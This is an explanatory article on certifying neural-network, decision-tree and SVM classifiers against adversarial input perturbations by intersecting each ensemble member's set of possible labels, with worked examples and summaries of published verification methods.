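# Certifying a classification by intersecting the labels that several classifiers could give near an input

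## What does it mean to certify a classification against changes to the input?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Neural-network classifiers are accurate on many tasks, but a change to an image too small for a person to notice can make them give a different answer. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. To certify a classification is to prove mathematically that no change of a stated kind can alter it. Most work on certification deals with one classifier at a time. With a group of classifiers, an analyst can instead work out every label that each classifier could return near the input, and keep only the labels common to all of them. How useful this is depends on what a proof about a single classifier involves and how often such a proof fails.

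### Scores, labels and neighbourhoods

Given an input x, a classifier computes a score for each class and returns the label with the highest score. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) write this as F(x) = argmax f_j(x) in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, where f_j(x) is the score of class j. If a classifier of handwritten digits gives "7" a score of 4.1, "1" a score of 3.2 and every other class a lower score, it returns "7". The margin over "1" is 0.9, so a change to the image that reduces this margin by more than 0.9 will flip the label.

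The neighbourhood of x, written B(x), is the set of all inputs that the permitted perturbations can produce from x, including x itself. In the general case, Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, require only that B(x) contain x. For images, the usual choice is to let every pixel change by a bounded amount. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A common bound is 8/255 of the full range, so each number can move by up to 8 in either direction, independently of the others. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

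A patch gives a different neighbourhood, in which the attacker can repaint one square of, say, 5 by 5 pixels however he likes but can't change the rest of the image. The square can go in any of 784 places. This is a rough model of a sticker on a road sign. A proof for one kind of change doesn't cover the other, because an image with a bright sticker lies far outside the 8/255 neighbourhood and an image with faint noise all over lies outside the patch neighbourhood.

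A classifier is locally robust at x when it returns the same label for every input in B(x). The same classifier may be robust at one photograph and not at another. Ranzato and Zanella also state the condition using the set of all labels that the classifier returns on B(x). The classifier is robust at x exactly when this set is {F(x)}, where F(x) is the label it gives x. The set version is more useful for what follows because it shows which labels are possible even when the classifier is not robust. For example, a classifier that can return only "7" or "1" near an image is not robust there, but we still know that it cannot return "4".

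### Why testing is not enough

The obvious way to check robustness is to run an attack program that searches B(x) for an input with a different label. The program typically takes many small steps within the neighbourhood, each making the right label less likely. If it finds such an input, the classifier is not robust at x, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on that input.

We learn very little from a failed search. With 17 possible values for each of 3,072 numbers, the 8/255 neighbourhood of a CIFAR-10 image holds up to 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780. The patch neighbourhood is far smaller but still holds about 10^183. A million failed attempts cover almost none of either. The typical perturbed image is harmless, but that doesn't help much because an adversary is looking for the exception. Li, Xie and Li (2020) observe in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that attackers who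 adapted to a defence have often broken it again, even where it had improved robustness in tests.

A certificate replaces the search with an argument that covers the whole of B(x) at once. Li and colleagues turn the question into a minimisation. Fix the label y whose stability is in doubt, and for every other label j consider the smallest margin that occurs anywhere in the neighbourhood:

m_j = min over x′ in B(x) of [ f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) ].

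If m_j is positive for every j, then y has the top score throughout B(x) and the classifier is robust at x. A positive lower bound on each m_j is enough to prove this, without computing m_j exactly. For example, if the true smallest margin is 0.5, then 0.2 and −3 are both correct lower bounds, but only 0.2 shows that the margin is positive.

### Sound, complete and over-approximate

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a false property. A verification method is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that prints "not proved" for every input is sound. It is also easy to catch every robust input. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a program can do this by running an attack and declaring the classifier robust whenever the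 attack fails. But such a program also certifies some inputs that are not robust, so its answers are useless as certificates.

Getting both is possible but can take a great deal of computation. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, exact verification is NP-complete, and De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the worst-case running time of the known methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. Much certification therefore gives up completeness and uses over-approximations, which are computed sets that include every real possibility but may also include unreal ones. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) describe a method that needs little computation and carries a lower and an upper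 limit for each number through the network, layer by layer. This gives a box containing every combination of scores the network can produce from B(x), usually along with many that it cannot. If y wins everywhere in the box, it wins everywhere in the neighbourhood. If another label wins in part of the box, there may still be no input in B(x) that produces those scores.

Ranzato and Zanella give an example small enough to follow by hand. Their toy classifier takes two numbers and returns +1 when its score is positive and −1 when it is negative. At the point (5, 1), the score stays positive when each coordinate moves by up to 1, so the classifier is robust there. Interval arithmetic treats the terms of the score as if they could vary independently, and it bounds the score between −9.23 and 12.74. That range includes zero, so the proof fails. For the same classifier and neighbourhood, a tighter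 analysis that accounts for how the terms depend on their shared inputs bounds the score between 0.20 and 3.07, which proves that the classifier is robust.

A sound but incomplete method answers either "proved" or "not proved". As Li and colleagues point out, when verification fails, either the classifier can change its label or the bounds were too loose to show that it cannot. "Not proved" therefore does not mean "not robust". Showing that a classifier is not robust takes a counterexample.

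Verification competitions distinguish between these outcomes. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong result. Even complete tools can time out. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists one, PyRAT, whose developers describe it as always reaching true or false on ReLU networks "given enough time", but the competition limits the time available. In practice, then, certifying classifiers leaves many cases unsettled.

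The heavy penalty for wrong results is justified, as a cascade examined by Mangal and colleagues shows. A cascade tries several classifiers in a fixed order and uses the first one whose own certificate succeeds. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, this cascade gave a correct and supposedly certified answer for 96.33% of test images, but the certificate for the cascade as a whole was unsound. Their attack found an adversarial example inside the neighbourhood for 88.71% of those images, and only 11.17% of the test set was still correctly classified under attack. Szász and colleagues stress a smaller problem that affects even sound methods. The proof applies to the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers and can behave differently.

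### Robust and correct are different things

A classifier is locally robust at an input if its label stays the same throughout a neighbourhood of that input, whether or not the label is correct. A classifier that returns "cat" for every image is therefore robust at every input, for any neighbourhood, but it is wrong nine times out of ten on a test set with ten equally common classes.

The gap also appears in serious classifiers. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports results for a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The certification method averages predictions over random noise and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. It certified 70.06% of the images at the radius tested, but only 56.08% were both certified and correctly labelled, so about one in five certified images had a stable label that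 was wrong.

The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. If the method is sound, certified accuracy is at most the robust accuracy, which is the accuracy under the worst permitted attack. Robust accuracy is at most the accuracy on clean (unperturbed) inputs. Certified accuracy can underestimate robust accuracy because the method may fail to certify an input that is robust, while testing with actual attacks can overestimate it because they may miss adversarial examples.

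The gap between clean and certified accuracy is still large. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 85.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75, which it presents as better than all the earlier methods it compared. Some of the gap comes from loose analysis and some from classifiers that are actually fragile. Training can narrow it, but with drawbacks. De Palma explains that networks trained on adversarial examples resist attacks well but verifiers cannot certify them in reasonable time, while networks trained to be easy to certify lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. Melis and colleagues and De Palma both try to reduce this tradeoff by having an easily certified network learn from one trained to resist attacks. This helps (Melis and colleagues gain up to 5.40 percentage points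 of certified accuracy over a rival form of such teaching), but De Palma still describes the ordinary accuracy of the best certifiable networks as far from ideal.

### Abstaining, and asking more than one classifier

A system that cannot certify an answer can abstain, which means it returns no label and leaves the case to a person or a slower procedure. Zargarbashi and colleagues treat this as the standard use of a certificate: the system runs it on each input, uses the prediction if the certificate succeeds, and abstains if it does not. Abstaining avoids some errors but reduces coverage. With certified accuracies like those above, a system that acted only on certified answers would abstain on many inputs that it had classified correctly.

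Abstention also suggests a way to use several classifiers together. An ensemble is a set of classifiers, called members and written f_i, that all receive the same input, with a rule for combining their labels. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, study several such rules, including the unanimity rule, which returns a label when all members give it for the input received and otherwise abstains. This rule makes an attack harder, because the attacker must find a single input on which all members give the same wrong label. If the attacker fools only one member, or fools every member into giving a different wrong label, the ensemble abstains.

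Jonas and Evans tried this on MNIST with ten networks, each trained to resist changes only to images of one digit. On its own, the network trained to protect threes was certifiably robust on 8.5% of the test images. Under the unanimity rule, the ten networks together were certifiably robust on 85.4%, compared with 72.7% for a single network trained to protect every digit. The ensemble abstained on 9.7% of unaltered images.

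The simplest proof that Jonas and Evans give for a unanimous answer needs one member that is robust by itself at the input. If that member never leaves the right label, the group can never agree on a wrong one. The classifier that specialises in threes is weak over the whole test set, but on an actual three it is often robust enough for this proof. Jonas and Evans recognise that the proof demands more than the unanimity rule requires. Suppose that two classifiers agree that an image shows a 7. The only wrong digit that a permitted change can make the first classifier return is "1", and the only one for the second is "9". Neither classifier is robust at that image, so neither can be certified there by itself, and the simple proof leaves open whether their joint answer can be.

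## How does the intersection work, and when is an answer accepted?

An analyst can certify the joint answer in that example by comparing the two lists of possible digits, {7, 1} and {7, 9}. The classifiers can agree only on a digit that is on both lists, and "7" is the only one, so wherever they agree in the neighbourhood, they agree on "7". The same comparison works for any number of classifiers and labels.

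### The procedure

Suppose that an ensemble has n members, f_1 to f_n, and receives an input x. The set of labels that f_i returns on B(x) is its exact possible-answer set:

S_i = { f_i(x′) : x′ in B(x) }.

*Beyond Robustness* (2021) defines the same set, under the name "possible predictions", for decision trees, which label an input through a series of simple tests. For a single tree, a program can find the set by following every branch that an input in the region could take. For a neural network, the exact set is usually infeasible to compute, so the analyst uses an over-approximation, the computed set Ŝ_i. The procedure then has five steps.

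1. Run every member on x.
2. If the members return different labels, abstain. If they all return the same label, call it y.
3. For each member, compute a set Ŝ_i that covers all of B(x).
4. Keep only the labels that appear in every Ŝ_i. Call this intersection I.
5. If I contains y and nothing else, certify y. If I also contains another label, the case is undecided.

The unanimity rule returns y whether or not step 5 succeeds. The certificate is an extra guarantee about what the rule could have returned for a slightly different input. A cautious operator can also abstain on undecided cases, and the guarantee still holds because this only adds abstentions.

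Step 3 takes nearly all the computation. Adding another set can only remove labels from the intersection, so the analyst can stop as soon as y is the only label left. The remaining members then need no analysis, although they must still agree on x.

Missing labels in Ŝ_i can make a certificate false, while extra labels can only prevent the analyst from issuing one. *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (Kopetzki and Günnemann, 2020) computes both over-approximations and under-approximations of the scores that a neural network can give over a set of inputs. The under-approximation contains only scores that the network definitely can produce, so it may miss some. Attack programs also give an under-approximation of S_i, because they list only the labels they reach. If an analyst intersected these lists, a label that the attacks on one member missed would be absent from the intersection,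 and the certificate could be false.

An analysis that runs out of time can safely return the full list of labels. Silva, the verifier that *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) uses, gives a more precise answer by returning the over-approximation it has when it reaches its time limit.

### Why the certificate is sound

The claim is that if I = {y}, then for every x′ in B(x) the unanimity rule either returns y or abstains.

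For any x′ in B(x), the rule abstains if the members return different labels. If they all return the same label c, then c belongs to every S_i, by the definition of S_i. Each Ŝ_i contains S_i, so c belongs to every Ŝ_i and therefore to their intersection I. Since I = {y}, c must be y.

This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any kind of classifier. One member may be a decision tree and another a neural network, and the analyst may use a different tool for each. However, the tools must all cover the same neighbourhood. A set computed for changes of up to 4/255 can't be used to certify changes of up to 8/255, because it may lack labels that only the larger changes produce.

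The proof also doesn't use the true label. Jonas and Evans do use it in defining the corresponding property. They call an ensemble "unanimity-robust" at x if no permitted change makes all members return the same wrong label. That definition suits a test set, where the experimenter knows the true labels. When a system is in use, the true label is unknown, so the certificate can only concern y, the label on which the members agreed. The two properties are the same when y is correct.

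### A worked example with four labels

Suppose three members sort photographs into cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. The table gives four results the procedure could produce for a photograph, always listing the members in the same order.

| Labels returned for the photograph | Computed sets | Intersection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, cat, cat | {cat, dog}, {cat, fox}, {cat, dog, wolf} | {cat} | "cat" is a certified answer |
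| cat, cat, cat | {cat, dog}, {cat, dog}, {cat, dog, wolf} | {cat, dog} | undecided |
| cat, fox, cat | {cat, dog}, {fox}, {cat, wolf} | empty | abstain |
| cat, fox, cat | {cat, dog}, {cat, fox}, {cat, wolf} | {cat} | abstain |

In the top row, the analysis has not proved any of the members robust, and quite possibly none is. An attacker might get the first and third members to return "dog", but the second can't return it for any permitted change, so the three can't agree on it. They can't agree on "fox" because the first and third members can't return it, or on "wolf" because the first and second can't. The attacker can at most make the members disagree, in which case the system abstains.

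In the second row, changing one label in one set puts "dog" in all three sets, so the answer is not certified. It may still be safe, because "dog" may be an extra label in one of the sets, or the members may return it only for different altered images.

The intersection can be empty only if the members disagree on x. If they had all returned y, then y would be in every set, because x itself belongs to B(x). Likewise, if the members all agreed on a label at any other input in B(x), that label would be in the intersection. An empty intersection therefore means that they disagree on every input in B(x), so the system would also have abstained on every altered version of the photograph.

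The bottom row shows that a single shared label is not enough for an answer. The sets prove only that if the three members agree anywhere near this photograph, they agree on "cat". The members disagree on the photograph itself, so the system abstains. Returning "cat" anyway would follow a different rule, which would need its own guarantee.

### Eliminating the rivals one at a time

The acceptance test has an equivalent form that is often easier to work with. Say that a member rules out a label when its computed set lacks that label. Then I = {y} exactly when, for every label c other than y, at least one member rules out c. Different members may rule out different labels. In the top row of the table, the second member rules out "dog" and the first rules out both "fox" and "wolf", so the third member's set isn't needed.

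Verifiers already split the problem this way for single networks. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*, prove that a network is robust at x exactly when it is robust against every other label separately. They call this result straightforward but, to their knowledge, new. Their program bounds the scores that each other label could reach, then checks the labels in order, starting with the one most likely to outscore the network's label for x. It stops at the first counterexample. If the verifier can't decide whether the network is robust against a label, the program moves on to the next and reports "unknown" at the end unless it finds a counterexample.

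With an ensemble, if one member could return "dog", the analyst then checks whether another member rules it out. The case remains undecided only if there is a rival label that no member rules out.

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "targeted robustness" for the guarantee that a network maps no input in a region to one given label. In the paper's example, the designer of a self-driving car may insist that it never mistake a green light for red, but accept that it sometimes mistakes green for yellow. That guarantee alone does not make a network robust. A second network might mistake the same green light for red but never for yellow. If both networks return "green", that answer is certifiable under the unanimity rule, because the first network rules out "red" and the second rules out "yellow".

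Wan and colleagues and Gopinath and colleagues define robustness against a label slightly differently, and the difference matters for ensembles. Wan and colleagues require the original label to outscore the rival everywhere in the neighbourhood, while Gopinath and colleagues require only that the network never return the rival there. Suppose the original label is "cat", and a network scores an altered image 3 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 5 for "fox". "Dog" outscores "cat", so the network fails Wan and colleagues' stricter condition for "dog". But the network returns "fox", so this image gives no reason to put "dog" in its possible-answer set.

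To rule out "dog" for one network, it is enough to show that at every point of B(x) some other label outscores it, even if that label varies from point to point. Comparing each rival only with y will miss some of these eliminations. For a single network, this doesn't change the robustness result once the verifier has checked every rival, since a network that can return "fox" isn't robust anyway. In an ensemble, however, another member may rule out "fox", and then it is useful to know that this one can't return "dog".

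Training can produce members that are good at eliminating one rival label and poor at everything else. Jonas and Evans trained some networks to each protect images of one digit, and others to each resist changes towards one digit. The network trained to resist changes towards 7 met that target 98.4% of the time, but it was certifiably robust against all changes on only 0.2% of the test images. It is therefore useless as a classifier to certify by itself, but as one member of ten it could remove "7" from the intersection for nearly every image of another digit.

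A rough calculation, not a measurement, suggests what elimination could achieve with such a group. If all ten networks did as well as the one for 7, the only one for which Jonas and Evans give figures, each of the nine wrong digits would survive its own specialist on 1.6% of images. At least one wrong digit would therefore survive on at most 9 × 1.6%, or about 14%, of images. On the remaining 86% or so, the intersection would contain only the right digit, and the group could certify it wherever all ten members agreed.

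### When one member is robust

The simple test in Jonas and Evans, which needs only one individually robust member, is a special case of the intersection. If an analysis proves that member f_k is robust at x, then Ŝ_k = {y}, so the intersection I can't contain any label other than y. It does contain y, because all the members returned y for x. So I = {y}, whatever other labels the other sets contain.

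The simple test requires a single member to rule out every rival, while the intersection requires only that each rival be ruled out by at least one member. When both use the same computed sets, the intersection certifies everything the simple test does, as well as cases like the top row of the table. Jonas and Evans expect the simple test to miss the most cases when the members are vulnerable in different parts of the neighbourhood. They recovered some of the missed cases by averaging the members' scores, and did not compare sets of labels.

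*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the simple test for two classifiers that defend against patches. Its basic system always returns the primary classifier's label and adds a warning when the secondary classifier disagrees. Suppose both classifiers return "cat" for a clean image, and the secondary one is robust at that image. If a patch makes the primary classifier return "dog", the secondary one still returns "cat", so the system warns the user. If the primary classifier is the robust one, a patch can't change the returned label.

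### The closest published procedure

No paper appears to state the whole procedure in the general form given above. The full version of CrossCert comes closest, but it covers only two classifiers and only patches. Zhou and colleagues start from the observation that two classifiers are safe together if they can't make the same mistake, even when each can make mistakes of its own. One classifier masks parts of the image and looks for a consistent label among the results. The other classifies many small pieces of the image and takes the most common label. For each classifier, the analysis lists the mistakes that a patch might cause without setting off that classifier's warning.

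Each entry in these lists pairs a position for the patch with a label that the classifier might return if the patch were there. Zhou and colleagues add the pairs that contain the original label, then intersect the two lists. They certify the image if no pairs remain or if every remaining pair contains the label that the system returned.

Pairing each label with the patch position that produces it is more informative than listing labels alone. Suppose both classifiers can return "dog" for a photograph of a cat, but the first does so only when the patch covers an ear and the second only when it covers the tail. Both label sets are {cat, dog}, so the case is undecided. The lists of pairs have no "dog" entry in common, because no single patch position makes both classifiers return "dog". Comparing the pairs is equivalent to running the intersection once for each patch position and accepting the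 answer only if it passes every time.

When its classifiers disagree, CrossCert returns a label with a warning, whereas the unanimity rule returns nothing. CrossCert's certificate therefore guarantees that any change of label will come with a warning, which doesn't protect a user who ignores warnings. CrossCert can also certify a clean image on which its two classifiers disagree, and the clean image then gets a warning too.

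An earlier paper, *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023), also computes a set of possible labels for each classifier at each patch position, but it combines the classifiers by majority vote, so intersecting the sets is not enough. Its program tries every combination of one label from each set and checks that the original label always wins. The top row of the table would fail this check if its sets described a single patch position, because the first and third members might both return "dog" and outvote the second. Under the unanimity rule, the same votes would only cause an abstention.

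When the sets are computed separately, the analyst no longer knows which input produced which label. Analysing the members together can show that no single input makes every member return "dog", even though each member returns it for some input in the region. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) uses verification to select combinations of networks that are less likely to err at the same time, even on perturbed inputs.

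*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) uses a similar process of elimination for a different problem. There the input stays fixed, and the group consists of every classifier that fits a small set of labelled examples and whose margins change no faster than a stated rate as the input moves. Nobody could run all of these classifiers, so the method uses the labelled examples to rule out classes. Each example puts an upper limit on the margin of every other class at a new point, and the limit is tighter when the point is closer to the example. If the limit for a class falls below zero, no classifier in the group can return that class. The method predicts a label when only one class is left, and otherwise abstains.

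Khosravani's test rules out a class only when no classifier in the group can return it, so a single remaining class proves that they all agree. In the intersection, a label drops out as soon as one classifier can't return it. A single remaining label therefore proves only that the classifiers can't agree on any other label, so the procedure must check separately that they agree on x.

### Adding another member

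Suppose the classifiers in an ensemble all return y for x, and we add a new classifier that also returns y. The new intersection consists of the labels in I that are also in the new classifier's set. It still contains y and can't be larger than I, so a certified answer remains certified, and an undecided one may become certified.

A new member doesn't have to be robust to be useful. In the second row of the table, "dog" is the only rival left. A fourth member that returns "cat" for the photograph and has the set {cat, fox, wolf} would leave "cat" as the only label in the intersection, even though that member can return three of the four labels. A much more robust member with the set {cat, dog} wouldn't help, because "dog" would stay in the intersection.

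If an added classifier labels x differently from the existing ones, the system abstains, even if the existing classifiers had a certified answer. The share of inputs that the system answers falls by exactly the share on which the existing classifiers agree and the added one differs. Adding classifiers makes agreement rarer but makes the remaining agreement easier to certify. In the MNIST ensembles of Jonas and Evans, the share of unaltered test images rejected for disagreement was 5.0% and 6.0% for two pairs of networks, 7.1% and 8.1% for two groups of five, and 9.7% for the group of ten. The larger groups were not formed by adding networks to the smaller ones, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of adding one network.

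Jonas and Evans warn that strict unanimity may reject too much on harder tasks, and they suggest two ways to relax it. First, the system could merge related classes, such as "dog" and "wolf", when it checks for agreement. The proof above still works if the analyst merges the labels in the computed sets in the same way. Second, the system could let a small fraction of members dissent. The proof then fails as written, because the system could return a label that is missing from one of the sets. For example, if one of three members may dissent, "dog" becomes possible again in the top row of the table, because two of the three sets contain it.

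A small possible-answer set also doesn't prove that a classifier is worth including in the ensemble. If one member always returns "cat", every unanimous answer can be certified, but the ensemble can then answer only "cat", and it abstains on every photograph for which another member returns something else.

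## How is each classifier's set of possible answers found?

Nearly all the difficulty of the procedure is in computing the sets Ŝ_i, since intersecting a few short lists is easy. For each classifier, the analyst starts with the full list of labels and removes those that the classifier provably can't return anywhere in B(x). Methods for doing this differ greatly in how much computation they need and how many extra labels they leave, but most use the same basic test.

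### The exclusion test

The classifier can't return label c anywhere in B(x) if some other label j always scores higher there. The analyst therefore removes c when, for some label j,

min over x′ in B(x) of [ score_j(x′) − score_c(x′) ] > 0.

As with the margins of a single classifier, a positive lower bound on this minimum is enough to rule out c, and j doesn't have to be y. If j and c could tie, c stays in the set, because the classifier might return either label. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) shows an example of a tie. A group of 100 decision trees correctly classifies an image of a 7, but after changes of at most one brightness step per pixel, "2" and "7" tie for the top score.

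The test takes the least computation when the range of each score is worked out separately. A label is then excluded if its highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible score. In an example from Ranzato and Zanella, four labels have the ranges [4, 6], [0, 2], [5, 7] and [1, 4]. The third label always scores at least 5, which excludes the second and fourth, since they can reach only 2 and 4. The first label might still win, so the computed set contains the first and third labels.

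### Where extra labels come from

Suppose the permitted changes to an input are described by one number t between −1 and 1, and a classifier gives three labels the scores A = 3 + t, B = 2 + t and C = −t. Taken separately, A ranges over [2, 4], B over [1, 3] and C over [−1, 1]. A's lowest score is above C's highest, so C is removed from the set of possible answers. B's highest score, 3, is above A's lowest, 2, so B stays in the set.

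In fact the classifier never returns B. It scores 3 for B only when t = 1, and A then scores 4. It scores 2 for A only when t = −1, and B then scores 1. Comparing the separate ranges sets B's best case against A's worst case, although no single input produces both. If the analyst bounds the difference instead, t cancels out:

A − B = (3 + t) − (2 + t) = 1.

The difference is always positive, so B is removed from the set too, and the classifier is robust at this input. If every other member of the ensemble could also return B, the difference would settle whether the ensemble's answer is certified under the unanimity rule, while the separate ranges would leave this undecided.

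Bounding differences between scores takes little extra computation in a neural network, because the last layer usually computes each score as a weighted sum of the same numbers. Subtracting one label's weights from another's therefore gives the difference as a single weighted sum. Szász and colleagues set up the robustness problem this way, adding a layer that subtracts every other score from the score of the original label. When finding a label set, comparing the other labels with each other also helps. Ten labels make 45 pairs, and an upper and a lower bound on each pair's difference cover both directions of the comparison.

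The exclusion test can keep a label that never wins, even when the analyst knows every score difference exactly. Let t again range from −1 to 1, with scores A = t, B = −0.5 and C = −t. For every t, at least one of A and C is at least 0, so B never wins. But A is below B when t = −1, and C is below B when t = 1. Neither label beats B for every t, so the test keeps B. To remove it, the analyst has to consider A and C together, or examine positive and negative values of t separately.

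### Bounding the scores of a neural network

Interval propagation, the box method described earlier, carries a lower and an upper limit for each number through the network. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Its lower limit combines the lowest values of the inputs that have positive weights with the highest values of those that have negative weights, and its upper limit does the reverse. A ReLU unit then replaces any negative limit with zero. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. However, every layer treats quantities that depend on the same pixels as if they could vary independently. This is the same error as in the example above, and the ranges tend to widen as the network gets deeper.

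Linear relaxation retains more of the dependence by giving each unit lower and upper limits that are linear functions of earlier quantities, rather than fixed numbers, so that shared terms can cancel. The ReLU is harder to bound this way because it bends at zero. If its input z can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, its output max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least αz for any α between 0 and 1. The analyst can choose α, and the choice can determine whether a proof succeeds.

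Take a small network with scores A = 2.4 + max(0, t) and B = 2 + t/2, where t is between −1 and 1. The difference A − B is 0.4 + max(0, t) − t/2, and its true minimum is 0.4. Replacing max(0, t) with its lower line αt gives

A − B ≥ 0.4 + (α − 0.5)t.

With α = 0, the right-hand side falls to −0.1 when t = 1, and with α = 1 it falls to −0.1 when t = −1, so B stays in the set in both cases. With α = 0.5, the term in t disappears and the bound is 0.4, so B leaves the set. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition, searches for good choices like this automatically. Kaulen and colleagues describe how it improves its bounds by gradient ascent, a step-by-step adjustment similar to the one used to train networks.

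A third approach limits how fast the scores can change. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, explains a test that uses a Lipschitz constant, L. Moving the input by a distance d changes the difference between two scores by at most L × d. If permitted changes have length at most ε and j outscores c by more than L × ε at x, then j outscores c throughout the neighbourhood. For example, suppose a network scores an image 5 for "cat", 3.5 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", L is 4 for both comparisons with "cat", and ε is 0.5. No permitted change can alter either difference by more than 2. "Fox" is removed from the set because it is 4 behind "cat", but "dog" remains because it is only 1.5 behind. The constants apply to every input, so the analyst can compute them once and then check each new image with a subtraction and a comparison. However, the test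 is stricter than necessary at most inputs because the constants must also hold where the scores are most sensitive to changes.

### Support vector machines and decision trees

Interval propagation and linear relaxation are both forms of abstract interpretation, a method that computer scientists first developed to check ordinary programs. It replaces each exact value with a description of a set of values, such as a range, and each operation with one that works on these descriptions and includes every result the original operation could produce. The method also works for classifiers other than neural networks.

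A support vector machine scores an input by comparing it with selected training examples and adding up the results with weights. Ranzato and Zanella built a verifier for these classifiers. Their two-number toy classifier, which intervals failed to prove robust, shows how it works. The verifier writes the two coordinates as 5 + ε₁ and 1 + ε₂, where each ε can be anything from −1 to 1, and carries these symbols through the calculation. Errors from squaring go into one further symbol, ε_r. The score comes out as roughly

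1.635 − 0.681ε₁ + 0.001ε₂ + 0.753ε_r.

Most of the terms in ε₁ and ε₂ have cancelled, so the score stays positive even with every symbol at its worst value.

A basic support vector machine chooses between only two labels. With more labels, the usual solution is to train one classifier for each pair and let each cast a vote, which takes 45 classifiers for ten digits. Ties are possible, so Ranzato and Zanella define the result as the set of all labels with the most votes. Each two-way classifier has either a proven winner throughout B(x) or an uncertain one, so the label set can be computed from the minimum and maximum number of votes each label could get. Suppose that "cat" and "fox" both provably beat "dog" and "wolf", that "dog" provably beats "wolf", and that the winner between "cat" and "fox" is uncertain. "Cat" and "fox" then get two or three votes each, "dog" gets one and "wolf" gets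 none, so the computed set is {cat, fox}.

Decision trees suit box-shaped neighbourhoods particularly well. A typical tree compares one feature with a threshold at each test, for example whether x₁ ≤ 4, and follows the matching branches to a leaf that stores scores. The part of a box that satisfies x₁ ≤ 4 is itself a box, and so is the rest. Ranzato and Zanella show that interval analysis is therefore exact at these tests, so a verifier can list exactly the leaves that the neighbourhood reaches. Tests that combine several features need more complicated shapes.

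A forest averages the scores of many trees, and treating each tree's range of scores as independent can add labels that the forest never gives in the neighbourhood. For example, two trees might both test whether x₁ ≤ 4, in a neighbourhood with inputs on both sides of the threshold. One tree scores "dog" 0.9 if so and 0.1 if not, and the other does the opposite. The average is always 0.5, but combining the two ranges as if they were independent gives anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Ranzato and Zanella's verifier, Silva, can give a complete answer for forests whose trees use single-feature tests. When a forest is not robust, Silva also returns a whole region of adversarial inputs.

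Defences against patches find the set of possible labels by counting how many partial views of the image a patch can touch, so they closely resemble voting.

### Complete verifiers

A complete verifier can compute the exact set S_i, given enough time. For each label c, the analyst uses it to check whether B(x) contains an input at which c scores at least as high as every other label. If there is no such input, the analyst removes c from the set. If there is one, the verifier returns it, and the analyst can run the classifier on it to confirm that c belongs in the set. Because this check compares c with all the other labels together, it also rules out labels like B in the example with A = t and C = −t.

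Standard tools already accept questions of this form. In the verification competition, the search for a counterexample to robustness uses one condition for each wrong label, joined by "or". To test one label, the analyst keeps only the condition for that label.

There are two main ways to find a classifier's possible answers. One is to translate the network and the neighbourhood into constraints and give them to a general-purpose solver. The other is branch and bound, which combines quickly computed bounds with case-by-case reasoning. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how a verifier alternates between tightening its bounds and splitting the problem into smaller ones. For ReLU networks, the verifier usually splits on a single unit, with one case where the unit's input is negative and its output is zero, and another where its input is positive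 and passes through unchanged. The unit is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation.

In the small network above, splitting at zero proves the result without any choice of α. When t is positive, A − B = 0.4 + t/2, and when t is negative, A − B = 0.4 − t/2, so the difference is at least 0.4 in both cases. Larger networks may need many splits, since k uncertain units can produce up to 2^k cases. Good bounds reduce the number of cases by settling many of them early. A verifier can also split the neighbourhood itself, which works best when the input contains few numbers.

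A sensible analyst would first run the methods that need little compute on every classifier, then use the complete verifier only on rival labels that remain in all the sets.

### Classifiers that average over random noise

Randomized smoothing is another way to find a label set. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs any chosen classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. This procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original may be as fragile as before. An ensemble that relies on the certificate must therefore use the smoothed classifier as its member, which means running the original many times for each input.

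Smoothing works because a small shift in the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the probability of each label can't change much either. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every input number, and the permitted changes have Euclidean length at most r. If a label has probability p at x, a standard result puts its probability at any permitted altered input between

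Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The exclusion test applies to these probabilities just as it does to scores.

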